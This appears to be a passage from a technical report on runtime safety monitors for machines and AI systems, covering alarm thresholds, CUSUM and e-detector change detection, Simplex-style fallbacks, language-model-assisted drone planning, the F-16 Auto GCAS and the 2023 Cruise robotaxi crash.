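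Predictive Semantic Safety depends less on a quick forecast because the slow model's forecast covers several seconds. The software requests a new forecast every second and uses the latest valid one to check the robot's movements. If a forecast arrives late, less of it remains usable, but the predicted time of the fall doesn't change. When no valid forecast remains, the robot carries out an emergency response instead of assuming the way is clear. Some planners similarly keep a fallback available while a slow model is running.

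A slow model can therefore help if it predicts the danger early enough to leave time for its answer and the intervention. If a model detects a loose fixture 8 seconds before it falls and takes 6.25 seconds to answer, 1.75 seconds remain. A robot walking at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² can still stop in time, because it needs only half a second. But a glass that a robot knocks off a 75 cm table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Reasoning that starts when the glass tips is too late to save it, so the monitor has to detect beforehand that the arm's planned path passes too close to the glass.

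## Setting the alarm threshold

Setting a monitor's threshold to warn earlier normally causes more false alarms. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a system will stay safe and intervenes when this falls below a set level. In driving scenarios, its longest warning before a violation was 15.84 seconds at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds.

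### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 hours, the monitor catches 95% of such situations, and it also raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.9%,

or fewer than one in 100. Catching every dangerous situation would raise this only to 1%. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would raise it to 9%, and one in 10,000 hours to about half. When danger is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the last few percent of detection.

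A good AUROC doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example of two bell curves centred two standard deviations apart, the AUROC was about 0.92, but a threshold that only one normal reading in 10,000 exceeds would catch just 4% of abnormal readings. At ten readings a second, that threshold would still produce a false alarm about every 17 minutes. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of warnings for software agents, showed in practice that monitors that ranked runs well did not necessarily give usable first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

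### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A single reading is usually weak evidence, but several slightly odd ones in a row can be strong evidence. Quickest change detection is the theory of how to combine them. It assumes that readings follow one distribution, f₀, during normal operation and switch to another, f₁, at an unknown moment. The aim is to detect the switch as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms rare.

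The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. For each reading x, the monitor calculates the log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)). This is positive if the reading is more probable after the change than before it, and negative otherwise. The monitor adds it to a running total W, but never lets the total fall below zero:

W ← max(0, W + log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))).

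The detector raises an alarm when its running total, W, reaches a threshold b. W is not allowed to fall below zero, because a long quiet period would otherwise build up a large negative total that evidence of a real change would first have to cancel.

Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the change moves the centre to 1. The log-likelihood ratio for a reading x is x − 0.5. For readings of 0.3, −0.8, 1.7, 0.9, −0.1 and 2.2, the running total is 0, 0, 1.2, 1.6, 1.0 and 2.7.

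*Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review of the theory, gives two results that make CUSUM useful for setting thresholds:

- The average interval between false alarms is at least e^b readings.
- The average detection delay is approximately b/D readings, when b is large.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀, which is the average amount of evidence each reading provides once the change has happened. It is close to zero when the two distributions are almost the same. If both are bell curves of the same width and their means differ by s standard deviations, D is s²/2.

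Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are very rare, no method with the same false-alarm interval as CUSUM can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. Later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. These results assume independent readings and full knowledge of their distributions before and after the change, which designers don't have for an unprecedented danger.

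### An example with ten readings a second

Suppose a monitor takes ten readings a second and its designers will accept one false alarm per 1,000 hours. That is 36 million readings, so the threshold is

b = ln(36,000,000) ≈ 17.4.

The table gives the approximate delay for shifts of different sizes, with CUSUM tuned to each shift. The last column gives the delay for a monitor that compares each reading with a fixed threshold and has the same false-alarm interval.

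| Shift, in standard deviations | Evidence per reading, D | Delay with CUSUM | Delay using single readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 13.9 s | 68 hours |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 s | 6 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 s | 5.5 minutes |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.4 s | 13 s |

Accumulating evidence therefore helps a lot, but it may not be enough. In the braking example, the car was travelling at 13.4 m/s and had one second to detect the problem and decide what to do. CUSUM would detect a shift of three standard deviations in time, but a shift of one standard deviation about 2.5 seconds too late.

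Lowering the threshold b shortens the delay but makes false alarms much more frequent. To detect a shift of one standard deviation in one second, b would have to fall to 5, and the guaranteed interval between false alarms would shrink from 1,000 hours to about 15 seconds. Improving the score helps much more, because doubling the separation between normal and dangerous readings cuts the delay to a quarter. Making false alarms ten times rarer requires raising b by only 2.3, which adds about half a second to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.05 seconds for a shift of three.

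Requiring several suspicious readings in a row, as in the braking example, doesn't necessarily bring earlier alarms either. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested this on monitors that check a language model's output for failures, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flags allowed a lower threshold at the same false-alarm rate, so the monitors flagged more of the text before a failure. But the first alarm came no earlier, because it could only be raised once the run of flags was complete.

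Real monitors can be much slower than the theoretical limit. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studied how quickly a monitor can detect that a language model has started making things up. Itkin estimated a divergence of 3.5 using 33 measurements per token, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible average delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens for the cases it caught, and every detector caught fewer than a third of cases. Counting missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

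Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured only about 22% of the available evidence. The estimate of the limit is rather uncertain because it assumes the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and Itkin found that this assumption fits them poorly.

### When nobody knows what the danger will look like

CUSUM needs f₁, the distribution of readings once the danger has begun. For an unprecedented situation, designers have to guess.

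Suppose the detector is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, but the real shift is only half that. Each reading adds x − 0.5 to the total, and x averages 0.5, so the total has no average upward drift. Random variation will still bring it to the threshold of 17.4, after roughly half a minute. A detector tuned to the half-deviation shift would take about 14 seconds. If the real shift is only a quarter of a standard deviation, the total in the original detector drifts downward on average, and detection takes more than an hour.

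The simplest remedy is to tune the detector to the smallest shift worth detecting. It will then catch everything larger, but it will be slow to catch the large shifts, which may be the most urgent. There are two more flexible approaches:

- **The generalised likelihood ratio** estimates the shift from the data. At each reading, the monitor finds the starting time and size of shift that best explain the recent readings, and raises an alarm if the evidence for that shift is strong enough. It has to store past readings and search through them again each time, so designers often restrict it to a recent window.
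- **A mixture** runs several detectors, each tuned to a different shift, and averages their statistics (before taking logarithms). The detector closest to the real shift grows fastest and soon dominates the average.

*Quickest Change Detection* reports that, under suitable conditions, the delay of both methods approaches that of a detector that knows the shift, as the permitted false-alarm rate goes to zero. At realistic rates their delay is longer, because random noise is more likely to resemble one of the possible shifts when a detector considers more of them.

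*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a formula for this added delay. For bell curves and any shift from 0.5 to 3 standard deviations, the formula replaces the threshold of 17.4 with about 22.8 in the main term of the delay, so detection takes up to roughly 30% longer. The table compares the options, with all delays in seconds.

| Actual shift | Tuned to the actual shift | Tuned to a shift of 1 | Tuned to a shift of 0.5 | Mixture |
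|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.9 | about 30 | 13.9 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The mixture is never the fastest, but it is never very far behind, so it is a sensible default when the size of the shift is unknown. None of these methods helps if the danger doesn't change the score, because D is then zero and the delay is no shorter than the wait for a false alarm. For example, this happens with an unfamiliarity score on a flooded road when the training data contain plenty of floods.

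### E-detectors

Designers may not know the distribution of normal readings either. E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, can limit false alarms without that knowledge. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Imagine a gambler who stakes a new dollar before every reading, betting that a change has just begun, and reinvests all earlier winnings. The gambler's holdings M change as follows:

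M ← L × (M + 1).

L is the amount that each dollar becomes after the reading. The designer chooses the bets so that L averages at most 1 during normal operation, whatever has happened so far. After n readings, the gambler has staked n dollars and holds, on average, at most n dollars. If the monitor raises an alarm when the holdings reach 36 million dollars, the average time to a false alarm is at least 36 million readings. The designer can also use a mixture of bets by having the gambler split each dollar between them.

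The designer only needs bets that are fair or unfavourable under normal operation, and finding them can require much less than knowing the whole distribution. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They treated an average points difference of −1 or worse as normal and looked for an improvement to more than +1, assuming only that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points. They set the threshold for an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, which is more than ten regular seasons. The e-detector registered an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team in 2014.

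A monitor for a car would need to be much faster than that, and a broad definition of "normal" slows detection. Ram and Ramdas (2026) show in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that the shortest possible delay depends on the distance between the dangerous behaviour and the most similar behaviour that still counts as normal. Suppose normal readings can average anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, and the danger moves the average to 1. The nearest normal behaviour is then half a standard deviation away, and in the example with ten readings a second, the delay rises from 3.5 seconds to about 14. Designers who broaden the definition of normal to avoid false alarms in harmless conditions should expect longer delays.

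It can be better to make the monitor ignore particular harmless changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does this for models that predict which borrowers will default. Its monitor takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests only whether the model's scores still relate properly to who defaults, so a general rise in defaults doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. A car's monitor could similarly ignore overall brightness and test whether the car still responds correctly to what is in front of it.

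### Repeated looks at the data

A monitor that checks its data repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, assuming the days are independent. Itkin points out that the same applies within a single text. An answer of 120 tokens offers about 120 chances for a false alarm, so limiting the false alarm rate to 1% per answer requires a limit of roughly 0.01% per token.

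Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on census-style records, with no real change in the data. One of them, the population stability index, is often used by banks and other businesses. It sorts values into bins and compares the proportion in each bin with a reference. At its standard threshold, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, because batches that small varied too much by chance. With 200 records per batch, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised almost no false alarms, but it also detected almost nothing when Singh shifted people's recorded ages by up to 20 years.

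The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Singh reports that this greatly reduced false alarms but also made detection less sensitive. The detailed results don't really support the claim about false alarms, because the counts for batches of 50 to 200 records are identical with and without the correction. Theory predicts the loss of sensitivity, since a stricter threshold requires stronger evidence.

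Dividing the allowed false-alarm probability by the number of tests is impossible if the monitor will run indefinitely. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) criticises detectors that limit false alarms only within a single window of data, because the number of windows keeps growing. Its own monitor limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Statisticians call such guarantees "anytime-valid".

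Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is a stronger guarantee than a long average interval between false alarms. With an average interval of 1,000 hours, there could still be roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 hours. But Shin and colleagues note that the stronger guarantee makes detection slower as time passes, with the delay typically growing with the logarithm of the time before the change. For a car that has to brake as promptly in its fifth year as in its first, the average interval is probably the better target.

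For a short task, the stronger guarantee makes more sense. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a 2025 method for monitoring language models, which divides the probability of a run's scores among unsuccessful runs by their probability among successful ones. If designers accept a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, they can set the threshold for this ratio at 1/0.05 = 20. A threshold calibrated on past runs can be lower and catch more failures, but its guarantee depends on those runs being reasonably representative. Either way, the designers need to know what scores look like in unsuccessful runs, and scores from past failures may not resemble those from an unprecedented one.

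*Learn then Bet* (2026) includes the requirements for reliable alarms in the training of a monitor for software agents, instead of training it first and choosing a threshold afterwards. An error budget controls the trade-off between detection and avoiding false interventions.

Thresholds also need to be reset when the system changes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 0.5 billion in a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. With calibration on the old model's scores, the miss rate rose to 16.4%, missing the target of below 10%. Fresh calibration kept it at 9.9%. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a monitor's guarantees may no longer hold once it detects a lasting change in conditions, and developers may need to rebuild them.

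### Correlated readings

Readings taken a tenth of a second apart are rarely independent. If fog makes one camera image look odd, it will make the next one look odd too, and a monitor that treats the two images as independent will count the same evidence repeatedly.

In an extreme case, a sensor updates once a second, but the monitor reads it ten times a second and treats every reading as new. Each piece of evidence then counts ten times, so the total reaches 17.4 when the real evidence is only 1.74. The guaranteed interval between false alarms falls from 1,000 hours to about six seconds.

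The theory can handle correlated readings if designers know the form of the correlation. *Quickest Change Detection* describes a version of CUSUM that judges each reading by how probable it is given all the previous ones, and the average interval between false alarms is still at least e^b. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives some evidence that sequential guarantees hold when their assumptions do. In all 148 test cases in which the environment stayed within the model's permitted range, false alarms stayed below the set limit.

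In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested what happens when the assumptions fail. They used a monitor to decide when software should adjust forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. The monitor tests the assumption that each new error score is equally likely to take any rank among the recent ones. All 135 of their runs raised an alarm, although with a 5% limit on false alarms, only about seven would be expected to if the assumption held.

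Real changes in the data may have caused some of these alarms, so Han and Qu ran two further tests. The monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs when they gave it independent artificial scores, but in all 60 when they ran the whole forecasting system on artificial data with no change in the underlying pattern. The system's adjustments had apparently made its scores depend on one another. Part of the dependence came from the set-up, since consecutive forecasts covered almost the same period.

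E-detectors did no better on the recorded scores. They raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000, because their bets relied on the same false assumption. An e-detector with different bets might have worked, but Han and Qu's results are a good reason to count alarms on ordinary recordings from the real system before trusting any formula. If there are far more alarms than expected, designers can take readings less often, model the correlation, or set the threshold directly from long recordings.

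### Matching the threshold to the cost of intervening

A gentle slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary costs little, whereas an unnecessary emergency stop can injure passengers or cause a collision. There is therefore no reason to use one threshold for every intervention. If p is the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of intervening unnecessarily and H the harm that the intervention would prevent, intervening is worthwhile when

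p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Equivalently, the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), must exceed C/H. The table applies this rule with invented costs, assuming that the danger again arises once in 10,000 hours, or 360 million readings, and that the harm is 1,000 units. The thresholds are on the same scale as b, and the delays are for shifts of one and two standard deviations.

| Intervention | Cost if unnecessary | Probability of danger required | Threshold | Average interval between false alarms | Delay |
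|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow slightly | 1 | 0.1% | 12.8 | at least 10 hours | 2.6 s or 0.6 s |
| Slow a lot | 10 | 1% | 15.1 | at least 100 hours | 3.0 s or 0.8 s |
| Emergency stop | 100 | 9% | 17.4 | at least 1,000 hours | 3.5 s or 0.9 s |

At least for the smaller shift, the car slows slightly almost a second before it would make an emergency stop. The calculation assumes that each intervention would prevent all the harm. A slight slowdown often won't, so it should have a smaller H and therefore a higher threshold.

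This simple rule ignores the option to wait for another reading. Albert Shiryaev's formulation of the problem includes that option, and minimises the expected delay plus a penalty for a false alarm. After each reading, the monitor updates the probability that the change has already happened, and it raises an alarm when that probability passes a fixed level. *Quickest Change Detection* reports simulations with a shift of one standard deviation that occurs after 100 readings on average. The delay averaged 6.9 readings when 12% of alarms were false, and 13.9 when 0.56% were false.

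The monitor can also use the same probability to decide when to run a more demanding check. In one version of Shiryaev's method, the monitor skips readings while the probability of a change is low. For normally distributed data and moderate false-alarm rates, this more than halved the number of readings and lengthened the delay by no more than 10%. A monitor that pairs a fast model with a slow one, like HD-Guard, could use a similar rule to decide when to run the slow one.

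Shiryaev's method assumes a known frequency of danger, and the cost rule also needs an estimate of the harm. Designers can only guess at these for an unprecedented situation, but the threshold depends on their logarithms, which reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If designers think a danger is ten times rarer than it really is, they will set the threshold 2.3 too high, which delays detection of a one-deviation shift by about half a second.

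False alarms can also do much more harm than designers expect. In Han and Qu's experiment, each alarm made the forecasting software adapt faster and reset part of its memory. During one difficult stretch of weather data, repeated alarms kept this response active, and the peak error was about 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the errors grew so large that the researchers' safeguard ended every run. A much simpler rule, which limited the influence of any reading above a fixed cutoff, had no statistical guarantee but protected the forecasts well against isolated bad readings.

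## Preparing an intervention that works without a diagnosis

In an unprecedented situation, the system usually has to respond to an alarm before anyone knows the cause. A table that prescribes a response for each fault is little help, because choosing from it requires a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to a harmful response. The makers therefore need a fallback that is safe for a wide range of causes, such as braking to a stop on an otherwise empty road.

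The fallback also has to be available when the alarm comes. A drone that loses its vision halfway across a busy road can't land safely, even with good landing software, unless it can still reach a field. The drone therefore has to stay within reach of one even while everything seems fine. Keeping a fallback available restricts normal operation, and much of the engineering goes into making that restriction as small as possible.

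### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, has three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the machine but is too complex to verify fully. A baseline controller is much simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller when necessary. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that this protects the machine even if the advanced controller has bugs. Engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics, according to *S3A* (2012). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) discusses how to pair a controller that learns by trial and error with a traditional one.

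The hard part is deciding when to switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable ones, from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The system has to switch to the baseline controller while its state is still recoverable.

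A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop from a speed of 2 m/s, so its state is recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least that far away. The decision module also needs a margin, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller can accelerate at 1 m/s², the robot could travel 0.2 m and reach 2.1 m/s by the next check. It would then need 1.1 m to stop, so the module has to switch when the obstacle is about 1.3 m away.

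For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the whole set of recoverable states in advance. For a complicated one this is often impossible, or the result is so cautious that the machine can hardly move. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, in which the software simulates the fallback while the machine is running:

1. It calculates where the proposed action would put the machine at the next step.
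2. It simulates the fallback from that point.
3. It allows the action if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere the machine can stay safely.
4. Otherwise, it starts the fallback instead.

For a car, the safe end state is usually a standstill. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback may end with it circling, and a spacecraft's may end in a safe orbit.

Because the software checks a path before every step, the machine always has a path that worked in simulation. Even an unreliable planner can propose the fallback, since the machine can follow the last approved path whenever the planner fails to find a new one. This method is weaker over longer periods because simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run. Choosing between the two methods is still a research problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time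 Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable states, and cites designs that reduce unnecessary caution by using several fallbacks instead of one.

Simplex suits unprecedented situations because its guarantee holds regardless of why the advanced controller is doing something dangerous, provided the machine behaves as the engineers modelled it. If spilled oil halves the robot's braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, and a switch at 1.3 m comes too late. An unfamiliar situation can therefore make the fallback fail too. The baseline controller and the decision module also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the protection disappears if an operating system fault crashes either of them, which is a good reason to run them on separate hardware, as one version of Simplex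 does.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

A decision module also needs an accurate estimate of the machine's state. If a drone locates itself by camera and a neural network misinterprets the images, the baseline controller may rely on the same wrong position as the advanced one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) proposes a method for this situation based on model predictive control (MPC), in which a planner works out the best moves for the next few seconds, carries out only the first and then plans again.

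The designers begin by identifying recovery regions, where the machine can stay safe without the network. A drone that has landed in a field, for example, doesn't need to see obstacles. While the drone is flying, the planner repeats these steps:

1. It makes a normal plan, using the position that the network estimates from the camera images.
2. It makes a fallback plan that leads to a recovery region using only sensors that don't rely on the network, such as those for speed and orientation. This plan has to work for any wind and any starting position within set limits.
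3. It requires both plans to begin with the same move.
4. The drone makes that move. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the drone carries out the rest of the fallback plan.

The normal plan and the fallback share the same first move, so a drone that receives an alarm one step later has already begun the fallback and can still complete it. The researchers prove that the drone stays within its safety limits if a fallback exists at the start and the monitor raises the alarm no later than the first large error in the position estimate.

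In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road that it was not allowed to land on. It stayed close enough to land on the near side, slowed down, and continued once it could land on the far side instead. Another version looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed, and came down on the road. The simulations used a perfect monitor, so they test the planning but not the detection.

To test both together, the researchers simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They set the alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to recorded failures of the vision network instead of successful runs, which limited missed failures rather than false alarms. A stricter limit again needs more examples, and a 0.1% limit would need 999 recorded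 failures.

With a 10% limit on the risk, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft braked would have ended in failure without the intervention. This is a strong result for a monitor calibrated on only 100 runs, but the calibration and test runs came from the same mixture of weather conditions. The guarantee weakens as new failures become less like the recorded ones, and the researchers say they can't put a tight limit on this loss without further assumptions. In an unprecedented situation, the fallback plan may still work whatever caused the network's error, but the monitor isn't guaranteed to raise the alarm.

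The test also counted any aircraft that stopped on the runway as safe. On a real runway, with another aircraft about to land, stopping could be the worst available response.

### Keeping several fallbacks open while a slower model reasons

In Fallback-Safe MPC, the machine can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends normal operation needlessly. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that checks an alarm before committing to a fallback. It uses a fast check to detect that something is unusual and a slow one to decide whether it matters.

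For the fast check, an object detector describes the camera image in words, and a small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares this embedding with those from earlier normal operation and flags it if it is less similar to them than about 95% of normal observations are to one another. This check takes about 0.05 seconds. A flag triggers a larger language model, which receives the description and a list of prepared responses, and either selects one or lets the system continue.

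The planner has to keep those responses available until the larger model answers. It plans a path to each recovery region and makes all the paths identical for as long as the answer might take. In the researchers' drone simulation, the plans covered 4 seconds and the answer could take up to 1.5 seconds, so for the first 1.5 seconds the drone followed a single path from which it could still reach either a car park or a field. It slowed down and descended to keep both options open.

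The researchers compared three planners in 500 simulated scenarios by how often the drone reached the landing area the language model chose. It did so in 15% of scenarios when it planned a recovery only after detecting the danger, 23% when it kept a fallback available but ignored the model's delay, and 100% with AESOP.

That 100% shows the drone could always carry out the model's choice, but the choice could be wrong. In a separate test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. Newer models would probably do better.

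The assumed delay was also optimistic. When the researchers measured response times for their real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. AESOP's guarantee holds only if the delay has an upper limit, and the paper does not specify what the drone should do if no answer arrives in time. The designers could choose a default response in advance, but it would have to be safe without relying on the model's judgement.

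The real drone's task was to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, it diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding area and hovered. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the fast check, but the language model correctly selected the planned landing. Such a false alarm causes only a short slowdown, so designers can set a more sensitive threshold than they could if every flag triggered an emergency landing.

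False alarms limit this approach. In simulated driving, a version of the fast check that compared images directly flagged 57% of normal scenes when its stored examples came from other routes, so a car with that monitor would be slowing down most of the time.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the student's aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

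Auto GCAS has the same structure as Simplex, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began immediately. It compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The recovery doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving. Defence Blog notes that the system protects a pilot who is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, and that the pilot can override it.

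The recovery begins "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system. The designers had it intervene this late to avoid unnecessary pull-ups. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving nobody protected. The requirements therefore put preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering.

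To decide how late an automatic recovery should begin, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 m in that time. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for deliberate low flying.

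Some of the rules prevent the fallback from causing an accident. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation system were faulty, for instance, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. The laboratory extended the system to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it eventually to protect more than 3,200 of them. The number of saves is good evidence that the method works in service, but it isn't a success rate, because it leaves out the crashes that the system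 failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily.

Auto GCAS can wait because its prediction is unusually reliable. The ground doesn't move, the map shows where it is, and engineers have tested the one manoeuvre thoroughly. A car in traffic has none of these advantages. A second danger also makes the problem harder. An aircraft that dives to avoid another may hit the ground, so engineers have combined ground and air collision avoidance in one system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a simpler alternative that keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most urgent danger first, but it may break one limit while staying within another.

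An intervention can come much earlier when it would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air rapidly lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Its Garmin Autoland system automatically took over and landed the aircraft, the first time the system had activated in service (AIN, 2026). It activated because cabin pressure had fallen below a safe level, regardless of the cause or the pilots' condition. The pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but chose to leave the system on.

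### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A fallback can also cause harm. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi with no passengers ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from an investigation Cruise commissioned.

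The taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her own signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times in the table are relative to the taxi's first contact with her.

| Seconds | Event | Taxi's speed |
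|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane; the taxi has been accelerating because its software predicted she would | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one | |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software stops tracking her, apart from intermittent detections | |
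| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | The software predicts an imminent collision | |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time | |
| −0.25 | It orders braking and steering because something occupies the road ahead | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her; the software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
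| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement | |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a restricted mode, and the taxi begins to slow down | |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for the last time, about 20 feet from where it first stopped | 0 mph |

The investigators found that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. There was barely enough distance, so the last intervention time was almost exactly when the woman entered the lane. The software took about half a second to order hard braking, and the taxi had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

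A faster reaction would have helped, but slowing down earlier would have been more dependable. At 10 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds would have had about 0.8 seconds to react over the same distance, more than the software needed. In a shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that a car should slow down when a collision is developing beside it, even if it can't predict where the people involved will end up. To do this, the car doesn't need a catalogue entry for a pedestrian thrown from the next lane, a scenario Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical".

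The software then chose the wrong response to the impact. It used tracking data from just before the collision, when the taxi's own body largely hid the woman from the laser sensors, and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull over after a side impact. A map error also contributed to the decision to move. The taxi started moving again about 0.05 seconds after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already dragging the woman by then.

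General signals worked better than specific ones throughout the crash. The software braked because something occupied the space ahead, without identifying it as a person. It stopped the second movement because a wheel was slipping, without determining why. Without the wheel-slip signal, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them.

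The general signals still came too late to prevent serious injury. One crash also can't show how often such signals would work or how many false alarms they would cause. Koopman notes that braking sooner for unidentified objects has to be weighed against "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for nothing. The crash also can't show how often pulling over after a minor side impact prevents a second collision, since prevented collisions produce no investigation reports. Cruise paid for the investigation that Koopman draws on, the published report is partly redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that it presents the company as favourably as possible.

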